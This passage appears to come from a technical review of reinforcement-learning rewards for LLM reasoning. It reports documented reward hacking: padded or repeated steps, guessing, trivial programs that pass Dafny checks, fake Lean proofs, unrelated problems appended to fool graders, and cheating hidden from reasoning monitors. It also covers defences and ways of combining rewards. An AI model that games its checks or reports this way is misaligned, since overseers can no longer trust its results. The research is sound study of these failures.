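|---|---|---|
| Step judge | Whether each step seems correct | Padding, repetition, vacuous steps |
| Answer checker | Whether the final answer matches | Guessing, or trying candidates until one fits |
| Formal checker | Whether a formal statement or proof passes | Trivially true statements, mistranslation, gaps in the surrounding software |
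| Model grader | Whether the whole response seems right | Persuasive wording, irrelevant but correct material |

**Step judges.** *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that a policy can earn excessive rewards from a process reward model (PRM) by repeating unnecessary steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) found similar behaviour with judges that write out their reasoning. One of its rewards gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to the judge's overall verdict. Both the reward and the number of steps kept rising during training, because adding easy steps can raise the average step score.

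Models that learn to write judgments also exploit their rewards. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a critic model earned a process reward when its criticisms resembled human ones. The reward first measured how many of the human points the critic covered, and the critic learned to list far too many points. A stricter measure worked for longer, until the critic began repeating identical criticisms. The process reward then rose while the outcome reward fell.

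**Answer checkers.** The evidence that policies learn to guess is suggestive but mostly indirect. One sign is that Guo and colleagues saw shorter responses after training on easily guessed questions. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) found that policies relied less on their written reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions or knights-and-knaves puzzles, and they suspect guessing. Each character in these puzzles either always lies or always tells the truth, so three characters allow only eight possible answers.

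Ren and colleagues conjecture that the shortcuts they found in finished systems have a similar cause. When the reward depends only on the final answer, guessing a candidate and verifying it is better than giving up, and an answer found by search earns as much as a derived one. They propose a controlled training experiment to test this explanation.

**Formal checkers.** A program can satisfy its formal specification without solving the intended problem. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a policy to write code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One task, about packing cowbells, required only a non-negative result. A program that always returns the same non-negative number meets that condition, and the policy earned the full reward without writing the intended algorithm. In other tasks, the prompt contained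 a helper function that already solved the problem, and the policy called it.

Policies that write their own specifications can exploit the reward even more easily, since a condition that is always true passes every check. *SpecRL* (2026) gives such specifications a reward of zero. Otherwise, an empty specification that passes could receive a higher reward than a serious attempt that fails.

Models can also exploit validity rewards through mistranslation. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) trained a policy to translate mathematical statements into Lean and rewarded any translation that compiled. Even before training, the model dropped phrases such as "for every" or replaced a general condition with a single instance, for example by turning "this holds for every n" into "this holds for n = 3". Such translations can still compile, and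 training found degenerate shortcuts of this type. *FormaRL* (2025) adds a language model that compares the translation with the original. When a weaker model made the comparison, the trained policies' translations tended to compile more often but match the original less well. The paper warns that a policy could learn to exploit this comparison too.

In the largest documented case, the model exploited the software around the checker. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes training a 560-billion-parameter model at the Chinese company Meituan. Around step 80, the share of proofs that passed surged. The training software checked that Lean accepted the file and that the target theorem was unchanged, but it let the policy edit everything around the theorem, and the policy had learned to produce fake proofs this way. The team wrote a stricter check, went back to step 80 and resumed training. The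 table compares proofs for 1,024 training problems from the policy that had learned the exploit and from the one trained with the repaired reward.

| Share of proofs that pass | Exploiting policy, step 100 | After the repair, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's syntax check | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Also leave the theorem unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Also pass the stricter check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The stricter check rejected 71% of the exploiting policy's proofs that had passed the original checks. The repair reduced this to 29% and raised the share of real proofs by more than 20 percentage points. Lean itself can have faults. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites a report by DeepSeek's researchers that their 7-billion-parameter prover exploited a flaw in Lean 4.9.0.

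**Model graders.** No published training run seems to show a policy clearly learning to pass off an invalid argument with persuasive wording. In the nearest case, reported in *ScalePRM*, the policy attempted the given problem and then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve. The judge graded the whole response and gave it full marks. With two versions of the judge, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps. An outcome judge worked until about step 400, then failed suddenly.

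### DeepSeek's case against PRMs

In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* gave three reasons for abandoning PRMs in training. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to determine whether a step is correct, because model labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but judged that their benefits in large training runs did not justify the extra computation. The paper describes this as a failed attempt but says it does not prove the approach unworkable.

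Labels have improved the most since then, as the Qwen team's results on flawed positives show, but process reward models still score poorly on recent olympiad proofs. The compute required has also fallen, and FAPO's error detector lengthened training only modestly.

The evidence only partly supports DeepSeek's claim that reward hacking is inevitable. PURE's runs on PRM scores alone all eventually failed, as DeepSeek would have predicted. The conditional reward model stayed stable without answer checks over one training run, though it might still fail in a longer one. Ten months after making the claim, DeepSeek returned to learned judges with DeepSeekMath-V2. Its verifier graded whole proofs, which avoided the problem of defining a step, and DeepSeek kept retraining it.

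Outside mathematics and formal logic, the difficulty of defining a step remains much as DeepSeek described it.

### Retraining the judge

The most direct defence is to train the judge on the text it has started to overrate. PRIME does this continuously, which kept its reward model accurate where a frozen one got worse. This defence requires reliable labels for the new text. Checking final answers does not catch invalid reasoning that reaches a correct answer, and if the judge provides the labels, they will not reveal the exploits it misses.

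Adversarial training searches for a PRM's weak points before the policy exploits them. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train two 8-billion-parameter Llama models against each other using a method called APRM. A generator is trained to turn a correct step from a worked solution into a wrong one that the PRM will miss. A program checks whether the altered step is wrong by comparing it with the original.

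| Edited step, according to the program | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The two models take turns, with five updates each. Half of the PRM's training examples are correct steps, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so the PRM does not forget old errors. On a problem about dice, the generator first miscounted the odd faces. Later it misread the problem's conditions, and eventually it took a plain average of probabilities instead of a weighted one.

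Juneja and colleagues used the resulting PRM as a reward for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy. The table shows accuracy on three of their five tests.

| Reward | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% |
| Final answers only | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| PRM trained on examples from a tree search | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% |
| APRM | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% |

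These gains are large for a change of reward, but they do not show directly that the PRM resists exploitation. The experiment did not compare the reward with accuracy over a long run, as Tiwari and colleagues did, or check whether the steps were valid.

In one example, APRM flagged a solution that reached the right answer despite cancelling a factor equal to zero. It missed solutions that applied a theorem without meeting its conditions, such as using the alternating series test on a series whose terms do not alternate. Juneja and colleagues think the generator had difficulty producing errors of this kind, so the PRM was trained on few of them.

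The program that labels the edited steps is another weak point. It relies on similarity of wording, matching names and numbers, and the order of operations. If the generator writes a valid step in an unfamiliar form, the program may label it wrong. The generator then earns +1 and the PRM is penalised for correctly accepting the step, so the generator can earn rewards by exploiting the program instead of the PRM.

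### Checked answers and proof of progress

In the PURE experiments, supplementing the PRM with answer checks on a tenth of the problems prevented the late collapse and added 4 points to the mathematics model's average accuracy. When step scores were summed, training collapsed early even with the same answer checks. A few answer checks can therefore limit slow exploitation of a PRM, but not exploitation of a reward that increases with every extra step.

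*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* proposes two changes to the PRM's scores to stop repetition. The first, called Clip, caps each score at a threshold η and then subtracts the threshold:

clipped reward = min(r, η) − η

With η at 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.2 gets −0.6. Ten repeated steps with scores of 0.9 would add 9 to a plain sum but nothing to the clipped one. The second change, Delta, uses the difference between neighbouring steps' scores as the reward. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so repeating steps doesn't increase the total. On artificial solutions with repeated steps, both changes kept the total reward within bounds.

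Clip limits the reward for padding but does not require progress, so a single empty sentence with a score of 1.0 earns 0, the highest total any response can get. A novelty requirement addresses this directly, because an empty step establishes nothing new. It also has the largest measured effect of these defences. Removing the novelty term from SPRING reduced the smaller model's share of solved puzzles from 54.0% to 19.3%. However, SPRING's check requires a puzzle with premises in formal language, and deciding whether a step in an ordinary essay adds something new would require another learned judge.

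### Measuring how early the answer is fixed

Some exploits leave no trace in the written reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues built a detector for them called TRACE, based on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. Like Yu and colleagues, they cut the reasoning short and force an answer, but they measure the reward that it earns. The TRACE score is the area under the resulting curve:

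TRACE = ∫₀¹ (expected reward after a share x of the reasoning) dx

A policy scores 1 if it could earn the full reward before writing anything, and about 0.1 if it needs the first nine-tenths of its reasoning to do so. The team flags a response if its score exceeds the policy's average score before training.

To test the detector, they planted loopholes in mathematics and coding tasks. One loophole put the right answer in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. Another made the checker also accept any negative number, and some policies learned to write ordinary reasoning and put a minus sign in front of the result. A language model that read the reasoning flagged little, but when these policies were forced to answer before they finished reasoning, their answers were already negative.

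TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 in mathematics for a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with leaked answers, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the 72-billion-parameter model scored less than 0.1. TRACE still exceeded 0.8 when only a quarter of the mathematics problems contained the leak. It also helped the team identify the loophole. They sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished them, and its answer was the problem numbers.

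Long-winded reasoning on easy problems also raises the TRACE score, so a policy that overthinks can appear to be cheating. If the policy was already cheating before training began, the threshold will be too high. One coding policy stopped writing any reasoning, so TRACE had nothing to truncate. Like CIR, TRACE does not measure validity, so a fallacy worked through line by line scores as low as a valid solution.

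Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach the policy to hide its cheating until the end of the reasoning, but they did not test this. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, rewarding CIR generally raised SR too, so the policy was probably doing more than delaying its answer. This is some evidence against the expectation, but Yu and colleagues' tasks had no planted loophole, so the policy had less cheating to hide.

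## Combining a logic reward with general rewards in one training run

Most of the training runs described so far used a logic reward alone. A general-purpose assistant also has to be helpful, safe and readable, so developers train it on general rewards too. They can combine the two kinds of reward in four ways.

| Approach | How it works | Where the rewards meet |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Each response gets several scores, which the trainer multiplies by fixed weights and adds up | In the reward for a single response |
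| Separate prompts | Mathematics prompts go to an answer checker, open-ended prompts to a preference reward model | In the update to the policy's weights |
| Successive stages | The policy trains on one reward and then on the next | In the weights, when later updates undo earlier ones |
| Merged policies | Developers train one policy for each aim and combine them afterwards | In the merging step |

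With separate prompts, an answer to a political question never gets a validity check, and a proof never gets a score for helpfulness.

### DeepSeek-R1's mixed final stage

In the last stage of training *DeepSeek-R1*, in January 2025, DeepSeek used a formula that looks like a plain sum:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

Each prompt used only one of the first two terms. Reasoning prompts used rule-based checks, while general prompts used a reward model for either helpfulness or safety, depending on the dataset. Only the language reward applied to both kinds of prompt. It measured the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read.

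The helpfulness model scored only the final summary of each response, to limit its interference with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the whole response. The helpfulness score still affected the reasoning, because GRPO reinforced the reasoning that came before a high-scoring summary even when it was invalid.

The stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek introduced the general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. It had found that longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking.

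### What developers did in 2026

Nvidia changed its approach twice within six months. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), published in April, it trained the policy in stages, first on verifiable rewards for many tasks at once, then on software engineering, and finally on human feedback. Nvidia mixed the tasks in the first stage so that improving at one would not make the model worse at another. It gave software engineering its own stage because those rollouts are long and slow and would have delayed training on the other tasks.

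In June, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used a single stage of verifiable rewards to cover safety and chat as well as mathematics and code. By October, for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia was training on verifiable rewards and human feedback together, sending each response to the verifier or reward model for its type of prompt. Nvidia then started specialised teacher models from the resulting model. The three projects also differ in models and data, so the change of approach alone is not evidence that joint training works better.

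According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced the mixed stage entirely. It trained a separate specialist for each domain, with that domain's own prompts and rewards, and merged the specialists through *on-policy distillation*, in which the final model writes responses and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to each token. Rewards from different domains therefore never enter the same reinforcement learning update, although the final model still has to combine the specialists' abilities in one set of weights.

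For tasks that a program cannot check, DeepSeek also stopped using reward models that output only a number. The policy itself now grades responses against written criteria, and training improves its grading along with its other abilities. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scores robust. However, when a policy grades its own reasoning, it may miss the same errors it missed while writing.

Mellum 2's developers avoided the problem by using no preference rewards. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check the responses to every prompt in their training data, so they did not need a reward model whose noise might dominate the updates. Developers who want to train on open-ended questions do not have that option.

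Using different prompts for each reward also makes results hard to interpret. If mathematics prompts always come with answer checks and chat prompts with preference scores, a change in the policy could come from the prompts or from the rewards. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes an experiment that separates these two effects by pairing each kind of prompt with each kind of reward under one training recipe.

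### How a sum loses information

When several rewards do apply to the same response, the usual method is to add them and give GRPO the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that this can discard useful differences. Suppose the policy writes two responses and there are two yes-or-no rewards, so each total is 0, 1 or 2. The team's alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

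advantage = Σₖ wₖ × (rₖ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

where wₖ is the weight of reward k. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch, which the table leaves out.

| Totals of the two responses | Add, then normalise (GRPO) | Normalise, then add (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
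| 1 and 1, each from a different reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(These figures use the sample standard deviation, which gives ±0.71 for two responses where the earlier examples would give ±1.)

When a response is compared with one that satisfies neither reward, GRPO gives it the same advantage whether it satisfies one reward or both. GDPO gives it twice as much advantage for satisfying both as for satisfying one.

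The last row shows a limit of GDPO. When one response is valid but unhelpful and the other is helpful but invalid, both methods give both responses zero advantage. With equal weights, the advantages also cancel in a similar case with three responses, where two satisfy only the first reward and one satisfies only the second, although Liu, Dong and colleagues claim that GDPO handles this case. The first reward gives advantages of 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the second gives the same values with opposite signs.

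Normalising each reward separately can also magnify noise. If a preference reward model scores two responses 1.00 and 1.01, normalisation turns those scores into ±0.71, the same values it gives a right and a wrong answer.

### GDPO's results

The first experiment trained small Qwen models to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% accuracy with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and it formatted 76.3% of responses correctly with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation would also distinguish total rewards of 1 and 2, but a model trained that way never produced the right format.

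In mathematics, the rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3, 4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

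GDPO did better than GRPO on both counts, but every model was less accurate on these problems after training than before. With both methods, the smallest model learned the easier length reward first, reaching nearly the full reward within about 100 steps while correctness fell.

Changing the reward weights did not reliably fix the problem. In the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. Gating the length reward, so that a short response earned it only if its answer was right, worked better. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's, but 12.3% of responses exceeded the limit, compared with 0.2% before.

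With three rewards for code, one each for passing tests, response length and avoiding crashes, training with GDPO led to about as many passed tests as GRPO, but fewer crashes and fewer overlong responses.

Other teams have since compared GRPO and GDPO, with less consistent results. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference in average coding accuracy at three of four model sizes, but GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest. In tool-calling tests in *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GDPO trailed GRPO in two of three models when there were two rewards, but led in all three when there were three. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GDPO beat GRPO by 2.0 and 0.6 points in turning questions into database queries. GDPO's advantage seems real but modest, and it may depend on the number of rewards.

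### Differences of scale and real conflict

If a preference score varies by ten points and a validity score by one, their sum mostly follows the preference score. Rescaling can correct this difference in scale. The two rewards can also *conflict*, which means that the update that raises one lowers the other.

Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two rewards, meaning the directions in which to change the policy's weights so that each reward rises fastest. A small step of size η along g₂ changes the first reward by about

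η × (g₁ · g₂)

Two rewards conflict when the dot product g₁ · g₂ is negative, meaning the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart. No positive rescaling changes that sign, so scale does not create the conflict, though it helps determine which reward falls. Suppose the policy had only two weights, with g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 1). A step along g₂ alone lowers the first reward, but a step along the sum of the two, (0.5, 1), raises both. If the second reward were three times as large, the sum would be (−0.5, 3), and a step along it would lower the first reward.

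Two rewards can also conflict on a single response. In the rain puzzle, response C, the agreeable wrong answer, had an advantage of +1.22 from the preference reward and −0.71 from the process reward. Response A's advantages were 0 and +1.41, and response B's were −1.22 and −0.71. The table shows the two rewards combined with equal weights under several rules, without adjustments across prompts or batches.

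| Rule | A: valid | B: fallacy | C: agreeable, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalise (GRPO) | +0.98 | −1.37 | +0.39 |
| Normalise, then add (GDPO) | +1.41 | −1.93 | +0.52 |
| Divide by the rewards' correlations (CorrGRPO) | +0.47 | −0.66 | +0.19 |
| Drop responses on which the rewards disagree (GD2PO) | +1.41 | −1.93 | No update |
| Count the preference score only if the steps are valid | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

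The first three rules all reinforce the agreeable wrong answer. Doubling the weight of the process reward under GDPO would turn C's advantage slightly negative, to −0.19, but the weight needed varies between groups of responses. The gate in the last row handles this group best. However, with the gate, a policy that rarely reasons validly would seldom receive any general reward, and a validity judge that wrongly rejected a sound response would also cancel that response's credit for helpfulness.

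A warmer version of A could satisfy both rewards, so a disagreement over one response does not mean that the aims themselves are incompatible.

### Dropping or rescaling conflicting responses

GD2PO starts from GDPO's separate advantages and discards any response for which they have opposite signs. A softer version discards a response only if too little of the signal survives the addition:

|Σₖ wₖAₖ| / Σₖ |wₖAₖ|

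For response C, this ratio is 0.52 / 1.93, or 0.27. The team used cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.8, and either would remove C. The method also makes smaller updates for prompts with few remaining responses.

Liu, Liu and colleagues trained policies on one reward model for usefulness and one for harmlessness, and found that conflicting responses persisted throughout training. In tool calling, the conflicts often faded early, although the timing varied between models. Compared with GDPO, discarding conflicting responses raised the average score from 5.60 to 5.70 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 5.76 to 5.81 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The same reward models supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so part of these small gains could be reward hacking. The gains in tool calling were mostly 1 or 2 points, while repeated runs of the same method typically varied by 2 to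 6 points.

Discarding such responses would be a poor fit for a logic reward. A preference reward and a validity reward disagree on persuasive but invalid arguments, so GD2PO would stop reinforcing these arguments but would never discourage them.

CorrGRPO keeps the summed reward and changes only the divisor. GRPO divides by the sum's standard deviation, which depends on how much each reward varies and how strongly the rewards correlate, so a reward with a large range can dominate the divisor. CorrGRPO divides by the square root of the sum of all entries in the rewards' correlation matrix, which is √(2 + 2ρ) for two rewards with correlation ρ.

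Hu and colleagues prove that this changes only the size of the update from each group of responses, not its direction, so the method can't resolve a conflict within a group, as the table shows. It also makes larger updates when rewards are negatively correlated, whereas GD2PO shrinks or removes updates where rewards disagree. For the same difference in total reward, a correlation of −0.9 gives an advantage more than four times as large as a correlation of +0.9.

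Gains are nevertheless reported for both methods. CorrGRPO raised average coding accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model to 51.5%, compared with 47.3% for GRPO and 48.9% for GDPO. The most relevant test of CorrGRPO used agents trained to complete users' tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the text that their tools returned. On a benchmark that combines both aims, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 42.0% untrained, 31.4% with GRPO and 47.9% with CorrGRPO. The model trained with GRPO resisted more attacks than the untrained model but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. For a newer 8-billion-parameter model, CorrGRPO's lead over GRPO on this benchmark was only 1.3 points. Since the two methods treat conflicting updates in opposite ways, their handling of conflict may explain less of their gains than their designs suggest. Hu and colleagues suggest that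 CorrGRPO may also benefit from preserving more variety in the policy's responses during training.

### Sending each reward to the words it concerns

A database query can have the right format and run without errors, yet use "at least 30" where the question asked for "more than 30". GDPO adds the format credit to the penalty for the wrong result and gives every token the same total. MRTPO, a method from Zhai and colleagues, instead directs each reward mainly to the tokens that determined it.

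Each checker has some information that explains its verdict, such as an error message or a reference query. MRTPO passes the finished response through the policy twice for each reward, once with the information from every checker in the prompt and once with that reward's information removed. Where the policy's predictions change most, the token is most relevant to that reward. If q is a token's relevance and q̄ the average over the response, the reward's advantage at that token is multiplied by

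(1 − β) + β × q / q̄

With β at 0.5, the value used in the main tests, a token with four times the average relevance receives 2.5 times the usual advantage, and a token with no relevance receives half. The total credit in a response does not change.

On database queries, average accuracy rose from 67.3% under GDPO to 68.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 71.6% to 73.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The gains were larger, at 2.4 and 3.2 points, on a test of instructions with unfamiliar constraints. The policies for that test had trained on five to thirteen rewards per prompt. In tool calling, the main benefit was faster learning. After ten training steps, 97% of responses had the right format, compared with 2% under GDPO.

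When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the multipliers within each response, accuracy fell slightly below GDPO's. This is good evidence that the placement of credit caused the gains. The extra passes made each training step 10% to 20% longer.

### Protecting earlier stages from later ones

When the rewards apply to different prompts, they conflict if training on one reduces performance on another's prompts. *CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) trained models on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the chat stage reduced the average mathematics score from 52.7 to 48.1. The mathematics stage then raised it above 52.7, but the chat score fell by about a point.

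The method records how each training stage changed the weights and extracts the main directions of change in every layer. In later stages, it multiplies the part of each update that moves along one of these directions by 1.2 and the part that moves against one by 0.2, and leaves the rest of the update unchanged.

The experiment is also a rare comparison of several ways of combining rewards on the same model.

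| Training of the 4B model | Mathematics | Chat | Instructions | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 | 41.4 |
| All prompts mixed | 60.1 | 43.3 | 35.9 | 47.8 |
| Successive stages | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 | 48.3 |
| Stages with distillation from the best checkpoints | 61.7 | 46.2 | 37.3 | 49.8 |
| CARE-RL | 62.9 | 46.9 | 38.1 | 50.7 |

Mixing and staging gave nearly equal overall scores. The order of the stages mattered more for individual skills. When chat came last instead of mathematics, the chat score rose to 44.9 and the mathematics score fell to 60.3, but the overall score stayed at 48.3.

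CARE-RL also includes a better judge for chat responses, which sets the evaluation standard for each prompt, then scores all responses to it by that standard. The judge and the protection of earlier updates each contributed about half of the gain over ordinary stages. Without the new judge, the method scored 49.5, slightly below distillation. Suppressing all movement along the directions of earlier updates preserved earlier skills best but cut the overall score to 48.7, because the policy could no longer build on what it had learned.

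### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, keep the rewards apart until the policy writes its response. Their method, PRISM, trains one positive policy for each reward and a single negative policy on responses that do badly on any of them. All of them share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. For each new token, every policy produces a score for each possible word, and PRISM combines these scores:

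z = Σₖ αₖzₖ − γz₋

where zₖ comes from the positive policy for reward k and z₋ from the negative one. With three rewards, the weights might be 0.55, 0.25 and 0.25 for the positive policies and 0.05 for the negative one. A developer can change them without retraining, and in a tool-calling test, raising the weight of one reward improved the matching measure. The computation grows with the number of policies, so three rewards require four times as much per token.

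On three sets of prompts for helpfulness and safety, PRISM improved the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model by 0.15, 0.12 and 0.04 over the best alternative. On science questions, the paper reports a lead of 17.8 points for one model, but this comes mostly from formatting. On the harder of the two tests, 81% of PRISM's responses had the right format, compared with at most 28% for the alternatives, but accuracy was only 33.0% against 30.8%. The paper also reports a lead of 8.0 points for another model, but the average used to calculate it does not match the paper's own figures. Calculating that average in the same way as the others in the table gives a lead of about 2.6 points.

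In reasoning tasks, mixing two policies at every word may not produce a coherent argument if one policy favours a valid derivation and the other favours agreement with the user.

### Which rewards the tests used

None of these six methods has been tested with a reward for the validity of individual steps.

| Method | Rewards in the tests | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | Right answers, passed tests, tool calls, format, length, crashes | 7B |
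| GD2PO | Tool calls, format, length; usefulness and harmlessness | 8B |
| CorrGRPO | Code tests and speed, tool calls, completed tasks and resisted attacks | 8B |
| MRTPO | Query results, tool calls, format, explicit instructions | 7B |
| CARE-RL | Right answers, explicit instructions, a model's grades for chat | 7B |
| PRISM | Right answers, tool calls, format, length; usefulness and harmlessness | 3B |

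The closest evidence comes from PROOF-R1, where updates from step rewards partly opposed updates from answer credit, even though both concerned the same proof. A preference reward could oppose step rewards more strongly, because it applies to the whole response. Suppose a response has a preference advantage of +1.22, and a step checker adds −0.71 to its one faulty step. That step's total advantage is still about +0.5, so training reinforces it.

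MRTPO addresses this kind of dilution, and it could use a solver's counterexample to locate a faulty step. A preference score usually comes without an explanation, so MRTPO would have to spread it evenly over the response, including the fallacy. Model judges can give written reasons, but Zhai and colleagues leave rewards from such judges to future work.

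## Effects on safety, honesty and instruction following

Rewarding a model for correct answers in mathematics can change whether it refuses dangerous requests, admits ignorance or keeps to a requested format. The reward measures none of these behaviors, but each update alters weights that the model also uses for other tasks. The training runs discussed here rewarded final answers, test results or safety scores, not the validity of individual steps, so they are only indirect evidence about process rewards.

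### Why an unrewarded trait can grow

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, wrote the paper with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety organisation Redwood Research. The framework is meant to replace largely qualitative arguments about these pressures with measurements, so that developers can correct the cause of a bad trait instead of its symptoms.

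The formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy also applies to behaviours that the reward does not score. Suppose a policy writes half of its responses to a problem in a confident tone and hedges in the other half. The confident responses are right 40% of the time and the hedged ones 20%. With an answer reward of 1 or 0, the exact solution of the penalised objective raises the share of confident responses from 50% to 61% when β is 0.5, and to 67% when β is 0.05. The share rises even if the tone played no part in finding the answers, as long as confident responses are right more often.

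The formula treats each prompt separately, but training a neural network on one prompt can change its answers to others. An update that makes confident answers more likely in mathematics may also make them more likely in medicine, where such answers may be correct less often.

### Refusals after training on answers

The most direct evidence on safety is favourable. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that training on verifiable rewards leaves a model's refusals of harmful requests intact. Their theory assumes that a response follows one of a finite number of paths, and that the path determines its probability of success, g, and its probability of being safe, s. Training reweights each path by w = e^(g/β), as in the exact solution from the first section. The safety rate then changes by at most

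|Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

where Cov is the covariance and E the average, both under the original policy. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

That conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. For cases where the assumption fails, Cho and colleagues give a second bound, the square root of the χ² divergence between the new policy and the old one. This bound is often too loose to be useful. If the original policy succeeds 20% of the time and training removes every failing path, the bound is 2, but a rate cannot change by more than 1. The theory also treats each prompt separately, so it does not cover cases where training on mathematics prompts damages the model's handling of harmful requests through shared weights.

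Cho and colleagues gave models 1,418 harmful requests from five datasets, before and after training, and used a classifier to mark each response as harmful or not. They report that, on average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after training on answers or code tests and rose by 24.8 points after supervised training on worked reasoning. The table breaks these averages down by model, using the paper's results for each dataset.

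| Starting model | Training | Change in harmful responses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Mathematics answers | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B | Mathematics answers | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B | Code tests | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32B | Mathematics answers | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Mathematics answers (GRPO) | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Mathematics answers (REINFORCE++) | −20.4 |
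| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32B | Imitation (OpenThinker) | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32B | Imitation (s1.1) | +34.3 |

The average fell only because of the two runs that started from Qwen's mathematics model, which had given harmful responses to 62.6% of the requests in the largest dataset. In the other four runs, harmful responses became slightly more common. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful responses on that dataset rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, which is more than sampling error would explain. Answer rewards therefore did much less harm than imitation at the same model size, but they still weakened the refusals of instruction-tuned models.

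*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of deliberate attacks on reasoning models. Automated attacks succeeded almost every time in some settings, and more attempts or longer prompts made success more likely. Long written reasoning can also leak private information from the prompt. Tu and colleagues do not attribute these problems to answer rewards alone, since they see similar side effects after imitation and preference training.

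### The safety tax

Damage can also run the other way, from safety training to reasoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define this *safety tax* as

max(0, reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it)

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) measured the trade-off between refusing risky requests and performing well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in two reasoning models. They trained each model to imitate safe reasoning from one of three datasets (SafeChain, R2D-R1 or STAR-1). They also trained each model by reinforcement learning on the STAR-1 prompts, using scores from a preference reward model.

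| Model | Safety training | Refusals | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | None | 26% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| | Imitation, SafeChain | 25% | 42.6% | 48.5% |
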